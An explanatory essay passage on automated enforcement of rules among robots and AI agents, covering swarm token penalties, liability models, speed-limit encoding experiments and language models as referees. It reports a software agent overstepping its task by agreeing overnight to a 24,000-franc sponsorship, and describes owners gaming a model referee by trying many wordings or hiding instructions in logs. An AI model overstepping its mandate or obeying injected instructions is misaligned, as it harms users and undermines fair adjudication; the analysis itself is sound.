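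The penalty made the false reporters run out of tokens, but it didn't change their behavior, because they were programmed to send the same number every time. Similarly, a yellow card in RoboCup takes a robot off the field whether or not its software can learn from the card. A penalty can therefore protect a group from robots that can't respond to it, so Szabo doesn't need his assumption about motivation in that case. But exclusion takes effect only after some harm has happened, and it doesn't repair that harm.

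### What happened when the robots became smarter?

Researchers have since extended the idea to other kinds of information. In *A Generic Framework for Byzantine-tolerant Consensus Achievement in Robot Swarms*, Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues had robots vote on proposed locations of food sources, and the winning side shared the losing side's deposits. Malicious robots tended to lose most of their tokens, whereas faulty ones could keep theirs or even gain some, depending on how bad the fault was. A robot's balance is therefore rough evidence of malice without any inquiry into intent, although a badly broken robot would look malicious too.

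In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar scheme on 12 real robots, as a model of a group with different owners. The robots had to agree on the colour of a landmark, and up to four of them tried to prevent this by reporting false information, refusing to vote, or both. In 160 trials with attackers, the group never agreed on the wrong colour. In five of 400 longer simulations with four attackers each, the attackers ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. In theory, the system can tolerate at most four attackers out of 12, so with four present, a single ordinary fault in another robot could be enough to cause failure.

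The attackers most relevant to Szabo's scheme stood in front of the landmark, sometimes forming a wall, so that other robots couldn't reach it. They delayed agreement about as much as robots that combined false reports with refusing to vote, but lost tokens more slowly. The contract had no information about who was blocking whom. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that robots could report physical attacks they observe and agree on who was responsible. The group could then expel the attackers and pass their identities to the police, so that the owners could be held to account. Pacheco and colleagues did not test this, and they describe physical interference as an open problem.

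Membership was fixed in all these experiments. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, let robots join during a run, and the 2023 rule failed in two ways. When half the original robots in a simulated swarm reported 0%, the average fell so low that the contract rejected accurate reports from newcomers. Robots programmed to exploit the published ten-point cut-off reported a figure nine points below the average, so they kept their rewards while pulling the estimate down.

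Zakir and colleagues replaced the automatic rule with a vote. Each robot submits a list of suspects, and any robot on at least half the lists has to leave. Newcomers can't vote until they have supplied a set number of acceptable estimates. Requiring ten worked better than requiring one. In one test, every newcomer was a false reporter, and each expulsion let in two more. With one estimate required, the newcomers voted out honest robots and the system stalled. With ten, false reporters made up as much as 80% of the swarm at one point but fell below a third by the end, helped by the researchers adding no new ones in the last 15 minutes. The swarm also expelled some honest robots, especially when the false reporters were the subtler kind. Most of these results come from simulation. The tests on real robots consisted of one run with eight robots for each of four settings.

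Each robot in this system uses its own private test to choose suspects, so an attacker can't aim for a figure just inside a published limit. Szabo wanted clear boundaries and plenty of notice instead. With private tests, an expelled robot's programmer may never find out what to fix. Secrecy is also less useful for trespass than for measurement, because a robot that stops just short of a published boundary is doing what the owner wants.

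### Who pays outside the arena?

Robots on a public street usually own nothing, so an injured person has to sue a human or a company. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes manufacturer residual liability for accidents caused by a robot's decisions rather than by something like failed brakes. The rule assumes that a human operator has at least some control.

| Who was careless? | Who bears the loss? |
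|---|---|
| Only the operator | The operator |
| Only the victim | The victim |
| Both | The operator, the victim or both, depending on the local negligence rule |
| Neither | The manufacturer |

The last row is unusual because the manufacturer would pay even if the robot had no defect and did not malfunction, as Parisi explains in *Liability or no liability?*. For example, if a delivery robot swerved away from a strange reflection and knocked over a pedestrian, the manufacturer would pay if neither the operator nor the pedestrian was careless.

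The aim is to give all three parties the right incentives. Operators and victims take care because carelessness would leave them with the loss. The manufacturer can reduce the remaining accidents by designing a safer robot. In the model, doubling the money spent on safety research halves the expected cost of accidents. Suppose spending $1 million leaves $1 million in expected accident costs, for a total of $2 million. Spending $2 million would cut accident costs to $500,000, and spending $500,000 would raise them to $2 million, so either choice would bring the total to $2.5 million. A manufacturer that pays for both research and accidents would therefore spend $1 million on research, which is also the cheapest result for society.

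Careful operators would still use their robots too much, because somebody else pays for the accidents that care can't prevent. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to solve this by charging for use. If each hour of operation adds 30 cents of expected claims, the manufacturer can charge 30 cents an hour, so operators would use the robot only when an hour of its work was worth the extra cost. Pedestrians have no contract with anyone, so the charge gives them no reason to limit their exposure to robots.

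The proposal is a theoretical model, and it leaves out much of what Szabo had in mind. It excludes robots with no human control and doesn't consider victims who use robots themselves. If two robots collide and both operators were careful, each owner is a victim, and the model doesn't settle which manufacturer pays for what. A bankrupt manufacturer won't respond to liability, so Guerra and colleagues suggest safety inspections for its old robots, or treating their continued use as negligence.

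They also expect manufacturers to build in better recording equipment, since proof that an operator was careless would shift the loss away from the manufacturer. The same incentive is a reason not to let manufacturers control that evidence, as Cruise's incomplete accident report showed.

The economist Steven Shavell proposed in 2020 that the makers of automated vehicles should be strictly liable but pay damages to the state. Guerra and colleagues object that victims would go uncompensated and have little reason to sue. In a robot contest, victims' weak incentive to sue would matter less, because an automatic referee could start every case. To compensate victims, the organisers could fine a robot 40 for a trespass that caused its neighbour a loss of 6, give the neighbour 6 and keep the rest.

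### Is it pointless to punish software?

Desai and Riedl doubt that penalties make sense for software agents. Human agents behave partly because they fear losing money or their liberty, but Desai and Riedl write that software is "not cognizant of penalties" in the way a rational person is. Developers train many AI models with numerical scores, some negative, but Desai and Riedl think interpreting a low score as pain is probably a mistake.

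They would rather limit what an agent can do through its interfaces with other software. In their example, a historian tells her shopping agent to buy anything on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book priced at $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other. It tries to buy the book, but the payment exceeds her credit limit and her card company declines it, which prevents the purchase without any need to threaten the agent.

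The historian is safe because a purchase needs the cooperation of a seller and a bank, and either can refuse. But a robot can shove another robot without anyone's cooperation. An electronic gate could block a robot at the entrance to a warehouse, as a bank can block a purchase, but an open yard has no gate, so the limit would have to be inside the robot, as with a proplet. An owner who gains from trespassing then has a reason to remove the limit.

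A penalty can give the owner a reason to leave the encoded rules in place. Desai and Riedl's argument relies on this kind of incentive. They point out that sellers and banks can stop accepting requests from a company's agents if those agents cause too many returns or disputed payments, which gives the company good reason to reduce errors. The software need not understand the penalty, as long as somebody who can change the software does. Their case against penalties therefore applies to the agent but not to the company that runs it.

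Some evidence suggests that language models respond to mentions of incentives. Gabison and Xian cite 2024 research in which offering a model a tip in its instructions improved its performance. But a promised tip is only text in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that a robot would behave better after losing real tokens, especially if nothing in its instructions or training mentioned the loss.

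### Harm caused by several agents

Finding the right company to hold liable is harder when several agents work together. Gabison and Xian examine systems in which one language-model agent, the orchestrator, divides a job among others that may come from different companies. The person or business that set the system to work could be liable for choosing an unsuitable agent. If that agent then chooses others, a claim for failing to supervise it becomes more likely. Holding only the orchestrator responsible would give nobody a reason to improve the agents beneath it.

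One agent's error can also mislead the next, so the agent that directly causes the harm may have responded normally to the information it received. When courts can't determine how much each party contributed, they may apply joint and several liability, which lets the victim recover the whole loss from any of them. Suppose robots from three companies drop a $90,000 machine while moving it together. If two of the companies are bankrupt, the third may have to pay all $90,000, however small its part in the accident. This protects the victim but can be harsh on a careful company, so Gabison and Xian recommend that the companies agree in advance, by contract, how to share such losses.

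In most cases, the software provider would probably have to pay. If a court treats the agent as a product, the provider may be liable without proof of negligence, which the victim normally has to supply if the court treats the agent as a service. A platform that connects agents could also be liable, depending on how much control it has over them. If groups of agents harm outsiders too often, courts might classify their use as a risky activity and make the people responsible pay even when those people took reasonable care.

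Gabison and Xian also suggest recording each agent's conduct under a permanent identification number, so that others can refuse to deal with agents that often misbehave. That would work only if owners couldn't easily restart the same software under a new number. Zakir and colleagues limited such restarts in their swarm by tying the admission of new robots to the removal of old ones. A contest could instead require a new deposit for every identity. But if a new identity costs 25 tokens, an owner never loses more than that by abandoning the old one, so trespassing for a gain of 10 with a 25% chance of detection is profitable again.

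## What is lost when measurement replaces human judgement?

Automatic fines are only as fair as the findings that trigger them, and Szabo wanted most of those findings to come from sensors. A commenter on his post objected that lawyers select their facts in hindsight, and that Szabo was turning descriptions of past conduct into instructions. The commenter also thought that judging justly takes emotion and empathy as well as reason.

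The claim about instructions goes too far. A driver who stops at a red light follows a legal rule as an instruction, and nobody has to tell a story about it first. Insurers and landowners also plan around rules that a court might never apply to them.

The point about selecting facts is harder to answer. After a dispute, a court can consider almost any fact that matters, but a program can use only what somebody decided in advance to record. Suppose robot B shoves robot A out of a charging bay that A had permission to use, and B's owner says that A's battery was smoking. If the arena has no smoke detector, the program will find that B committed the tort of battery and had no defence. A human referee could ask whether anyone saw smoke. The organisers could let the losing side bring new evidence to a person afterwards. Szabo's plan for human courts was similar in that the other side could answer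 the sensor evidence.

AI might also predict how a court would judge a planned act, which would allow the verdict to be given beforehand as an instruction. The essay *AI and Microdirectives* describes a hypothetical government that constantly tells each person how to comply with the law, down to how to cross the street. It presents this as a worrying future, in which nobody can explain how the system reasons and prosecutors use any ignored instruction as evidence. A robot has no freedom to lose, but its owner would still struggle to challenge an unexplained ban.

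### Clear rules with unclear edges

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases, in which a judge must decide what the word should cover. Lon Fuller replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. He asked whether the rule would keep out a working army truck that local people wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial.

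A laser beam gives "enter" a definite meaning, since something either breaks the beam or doesn't, but that meaning depends on the beam's height, which somebody chose. If the beam is 20 cm above the floor, a wheeled robot breaks it and so does a plastic bag in the wind, while a drone hovering at 1 m doesn't. The sensor removes Hart's problem of doubtful cases but leaves Fuller's, because a precise measurement can still miss the purpose of the rule.

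In baseball, for example, the written rule defines the strike zone as running from the hollow below the batter's kneecap to the midpoint between his shoulders and the top of his trousers, as he stands ready to swing. The system that Major League Baseball uses for challenged calls sets the zone at 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height and tests the ball only above the middle of the plate. A pitch that clips the zone at the front of the plate but drops below it before reaching the middle is a strike under the written rule, but the system calls it a ball.

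Earlier legal scholars had mostly debated whether machines should enforce rules to the letter. In baseball, the machine enforces a slightly different rule, based on a player's height instead of his stance. *Inside Baseball* (2026) describes this as a "deliberate gap between a clear rule and its technological enforcement". The choice may be sensible, because height needs measuring only once while stance changes, but it means that encoding a rule can amend it.

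### One speed limit, 52 programs

A speed limit looks even easier to encode than a strike zone. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in an experiment they presented in 2013. They gave 52 programmers the speed data from an hour-long commute and asked each to write a program that issued mock tickets.

The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The speeds came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius, and a second file gave the limit along the route. The students had two weeks and worked separately, in three groups:

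- One group had to implement the letter of the law.
- Another had to implement its intent, which could mean tolerating minor infractions.
- A third received a detailed written specification, which a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked and the researchers also explained aloud.

Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that students' programs issued anywhere from no speeding tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Programs written by students who followed the letter of the law were especially likely to issue far more tickets than a police officer would. A later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), reports that a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets in one hour. At most two police cars watched the same route on any given day, and often none did.

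These programs could produce different results from the same speed data. Suppose a car's speed is recorded once a second on a road with a limit of 50 km/h. The car travels at 52 km/h for 40 seconds, slows to 50 for five seconds, then travels at 53 for 20 seconds. Ten minutes later, it travels at 62 for ten seconds.

| What the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit | 70 |
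| Every unbroken stretch above the limit | 3 |
| The same, but joining stretches less than 10 seconds apart | 2 |
| Every stretch more than 5 km/h above the limit | 1 |
| Every stretch more than 15 km/h above the limit | 0 |

Every row is a defensible reading of "do not exceed 50". Under the first, a sensor that took two readings a second instead of one would double the driver's tickets for the same journey. Counting trespasses raises the same problem. A robot that parks with one wheel on a boundary and vibrates might break a laser beam 50 times in a minute. At 40 tokens per trespass, its owner would owe 40 tokens if that counted as one trespass and 2,000 if it counted as 50.

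A tolerance also protects drivers who are trying to comply. The Prius exceeded the limit on hilly ground even with its cruise control set at the limit, so a program with no tolerance would punish its driver. Afterwards, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

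The range of results overstates how much people disagree about a simple rule, because the researchers gave the groups different instructions. The students also had no legal training. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that nobody can encode a speed limit, but much better evidence that a simple rule's wording leaves out decisions police officers now make case by case, and that a programmer will make them if nobody with authority does. The researchers suggested creating an organisation to set standards for automated enforcement and making the code public. RoboCup already does something like this, with published thresholds and open-source automatic referees.

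### Should some enforcement stay inefficient?

In their 2015 article, Hartzog and colleagues divide law enforcement into detecting a possible offence, judging it and imposing the punishment. They argue that whenever a government automates one stage, it should preserve human involvement and some inefficiency in the others. If cameras detect offences, for example, a person should review what they flag.

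One of their reasons is that legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that officers would catch only some offenders and let others off. Another is that a program's designers have to decide everything beforehand. Their example is a robotic car that slides through a stop sign on snow and records that it stopped, because its wheels had stopped turning. They also value privacy and people's freedom to break an unjust law in protest. Those two concerns matter little in an arena containing only robots, but a robot there could easily make an error like the car's.

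Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Hartzog and colleagues cite research by Danielle Citron on "automation bias", people's tendency to follow a computer's recommendation even when they suspect a malfunction. Someone who has to review 500 tickets per commuter will probably approve nearly all of them. Officers can also use their discretion to favour some drivers over others, and the article accepts that automation could reduce this kind of bias.

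It might be better to give people fewer decisions. In the RoboCup league, software calls crashes, while a human referee rules on pushing and unsporting behaviour. The referee has time for these because nobody asks for a ruling on every bump. It is harder to work out which decisions should go to software and which to people.

### When is a fixed rule worth writing?

In a 1992 article, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards. He argued that they differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. Rules cost more to write because this is done before people act. With a standard such as reasonable care, a court does it afterwards, so each dispute costs more to decide and people find it harder to predict what is allowed. Rules therefore suit situations that arise often.

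Suppose a contest spends $10,000 to write a precise rule for jostling, which software then applies at $1 per dispute. A standard forbidding "unreasonable contact" costs only $500 to write, but each dispute takes $20 of a human referee's time. The rule is cheaper once there are more than 500 disputes. If the rule gives the wrong answer in 5% of disputes and the referee in 2%, and each mistake costs $100, the average cost per dispute rises to $6 under the rule and $22 under the standard. The rule is then cheaper only after about 594 disputes.

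Robots in a crowded arena could bump into each other and cross boundaries often enough in an afternoon to justify detailed rules for both. A storm that forces one robot into another's bay may never recur in the same form, so a detailed rule for it would probably be a waste of money. Kaplow's comparison therefore supports Szabo's use of detailed rules for boundaries and bumps, but not for necessity.

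An instruction to act reasonably is harder for a robot to follow than for a person, who can draw on years of experience with other people. A robot may plan its path many times a second, and each time it must determine which movements are lawful. A simple robot needs a number to do this, even if somebody had to choose that number without much evidence, as with the braking limits in driving formulas.

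In *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, Epstein (2020) argues for fixed rules between strangers. He says planners should first design the rules of the road so that no crash results from driver error if everyone obeys. When two strangers do crash, the court can treat compliance as a yes-or-no question. He calls this an output rule because it starts with the harm and traces it back to whoever caused it. Negligence is an input rule because the court has to examine the precautions each party took. Ignoring how careful each party was makes liability much simpler to determine.

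Epstein thinks new technology often needs new rules of the road but almost never new rules of liability. The law of collisions between strangers has survived the change from stagecoaches to railways and cars, and he expects it to survive driverless cars. He would require every autonomous vehicle to carry an identifier showing the one party that is liable for its accidents and has enough money to pay for them. That party could then recover the money from a parts supplier or anyone else involved.

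The speed-limit experiment weakens this argument less than it may seem to, because much of the difference between the programs' results came from how they counted offences. After a crash, there is one harm to compensate. Whether the journey contained 70 violations or three, a court needs to know only whether the car was breaking a rule at the time and whether that caused the crash.

Epstein also discusses a harder case for the yes-or-no test. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The backup driver was supposedly watching a television show on her phone. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona law requires pedestrians who do so to give way to vehicles. A court that asked only who had broken that rule might have blamed her, although the car's sensors had first detected her more than five seconds before the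 impact. Arizona also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians, which is a standard rather than a rule. The yes-or-no test gives an acceptable answer here only if somebody adds a judgement about care to the list of rules.

Epstein limits his argument in two ways that affect Szabo's scheme. He does not think one uniform rule can cover harm between people who have an agreement, such as a doctor and a patient, so the rule would not cover robots that have smart contracts with each other. He also accepts that earlier conduct becomes highly relevant when the harm was deliberate, as it is in battery. His argument is therefore more helpful for accidental collisions, which Szabo's scheme omits, than for the shoving it includes.

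Szabo himself doubted that anyone could automate the whole system without leaving some injustice. His doubt is fair, but human courts leave some injustice too, so it is more useful to compare how much each leaves. That would require giving machines and human judges the same dispute.

### Can a language model replace the judge?

Szabo designed his rules for simple algorithms because human-like AI was hypothetical in 2006. Language models have weakened that reason and also change Kaplow's cost comparison. If a model could apply the "unreasonable contact" standard as accurately as the human referee for $1 a dispute, the contest would have no financial reason to spend $10,000 on a rule.

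The law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran compared a model with human judges in *Silicon Formalism*. They repeated an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann in which 61 US federal judges considered an invented car accident. A passenger had suffered $750,000 of harm such as pain and disfigurement. Kansas law would cap her compensation for that harm at $250,000, and Nebraska law would not. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

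Some judges had to apply a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. Others had to apply a standard that selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The materials were meant to show that this was the state where both people lived. The experimenters also varied which person was more sympathetic, for instance by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

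GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard. The judges did so 52% of the time. Neither the model nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic person to a statistically significant degree. Gemini 3 Pro also chose correctly every time, and only older models without step-by-step reasoning did slightly worse than the judges.

The judges' answers did show a pattern, though. They applied the cap in 31% of decisions, when the law called for it in 46%. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard, which gave them more discretion. Eric Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her compensation. If so, some of the decisions counted as errors were attempts to do justice. But the judges were split across eight versions of the dispute, so the evidence for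 any particular motive is weak.

If every judge applied the existing law perfectly, nobody would make the exceptions from which better rules sometimes grow. This matters for a referee that has to build up precedents. A contest refereed by a model that applied the existing rules perfectly would need another way to change bad ones, such as RoboCup's yearly revisions.

The experiment also provides little evidence about what is reasonable. Its standard was designed to have one correct answer, which a good reader could find in the documents, but a referee deciding whether a second shove was acceptable has no document that contains the answer. In 2025 the law professor Yonathan Arbel examined that kind of question more directly, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions to compare models' judgements of reasonableness with people's. Some models followed the human pattern well. On negligence, like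 people, they gave more weight to social cues than to economic efficiency, so they would sometimes disagree with a program that applied Learned Hand's formula.

Agreement with ordinary people is a sensible test for a model that judges people, though popular opinion can be unfair. It is a poorer test for a model that judges how machines treat each other, because people have little experience of what two warehouse robots owe each other. Human writing includes a great deal about shoving in school corridors, but it may include nothing comparable about one robot nudging another away from a charger. A model trained on that writing would have to reason by analogy, as judges do.

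### Is a model consistent, and can an owner game it?

A referee that gives different answers to the same question is unfair even if it is right on average. *Silicon Formalism* cites a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win various legal disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions, even on the setting meant to minimise randomness. It also cites other work which found that slight changes in wording could change the answers markedly.

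Those are old models, and GPT-5 made no errors in 200 independent runs. Its true error rate on that material is therefore probably below 1.5%. But the runs covered eight versions of one dispute, with well-organised briefs from both sides, so the result can't be carried over to disorganised robot logs.

Owners could also manipulate the referee deliberately, and varying a person's job from paramedic to drug dealer hardly tests for this. An owner who has a copy of the referee's model can try out arguments on it in private, which isn't possible with a human judge. If only 2% of possible wordings flip a verdict, an owner who tries 100 independent wordings has an 87% chance of finding at least one that wins.

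An owner could also hide instructions to the model in a robot's log, such as a status message telling it to disregard the earlier entries. The organisers could prevent this by accepting only numbers and fixed codes, with no free text. But then the owner of robot B could not mention the smoking battery, and the model would have little more information than the simple program had. The organisers could also ask several different models and send the dispute to a person if their answers differed. That would catch tricks that work on only one model, although models trained on similar text may share weaknesses.

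### A "reasonable agent"

Lawyers could instead apply reasonableness to how a company builds its AI, and leave the judgement to a court. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for the developer's duty of care. It has four parts: checking the agent's actions against its constraints, being open about what the agent does and doesn't know, confirming its course with the user while it works, and keeping a log that investigators can use.

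Yao's examples come from software agents. In one, reported in March 2026, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would have a court read the log to find the point at which the agent departed from its task. The law already treats human employees similarly, since an employer is generally not liable for harm an employee causes while on a personal errand.

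The comparison with an employee can't be exact, because an employee who strays from assigned work can be sued and software can't. Yao therefore combines the comparison with the manufacturer's strict liability for defective products. California bars companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from relying on its autonomy alone as a defence.

A program with a complete log could check parts of this standard, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation before agreeing to pay and whether the payment exceeded a stated limit. The Davos agent's instructions apparently set no such limit, so someone has to judge whether a sponsorship was a big enough step to require confirmation. Requiring confirmation for every step would make the agent useless, but with no such requirement the log would only record damage after it happened.

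For machine peers, the reasonableness standard would help decide who pays for a trespass, but not whether one occurred. If a robot sent to fetch a crate takes a short cut through a neighbour's bay, its log may show whether the owner or the software chose the route, but the neighbour's claim is the same either way. Szabo's boundary rule could settle that claim on the basis that the robot crossed the boundary without permission, leaving the owner and the developer to argue about reasonableness between themselves.
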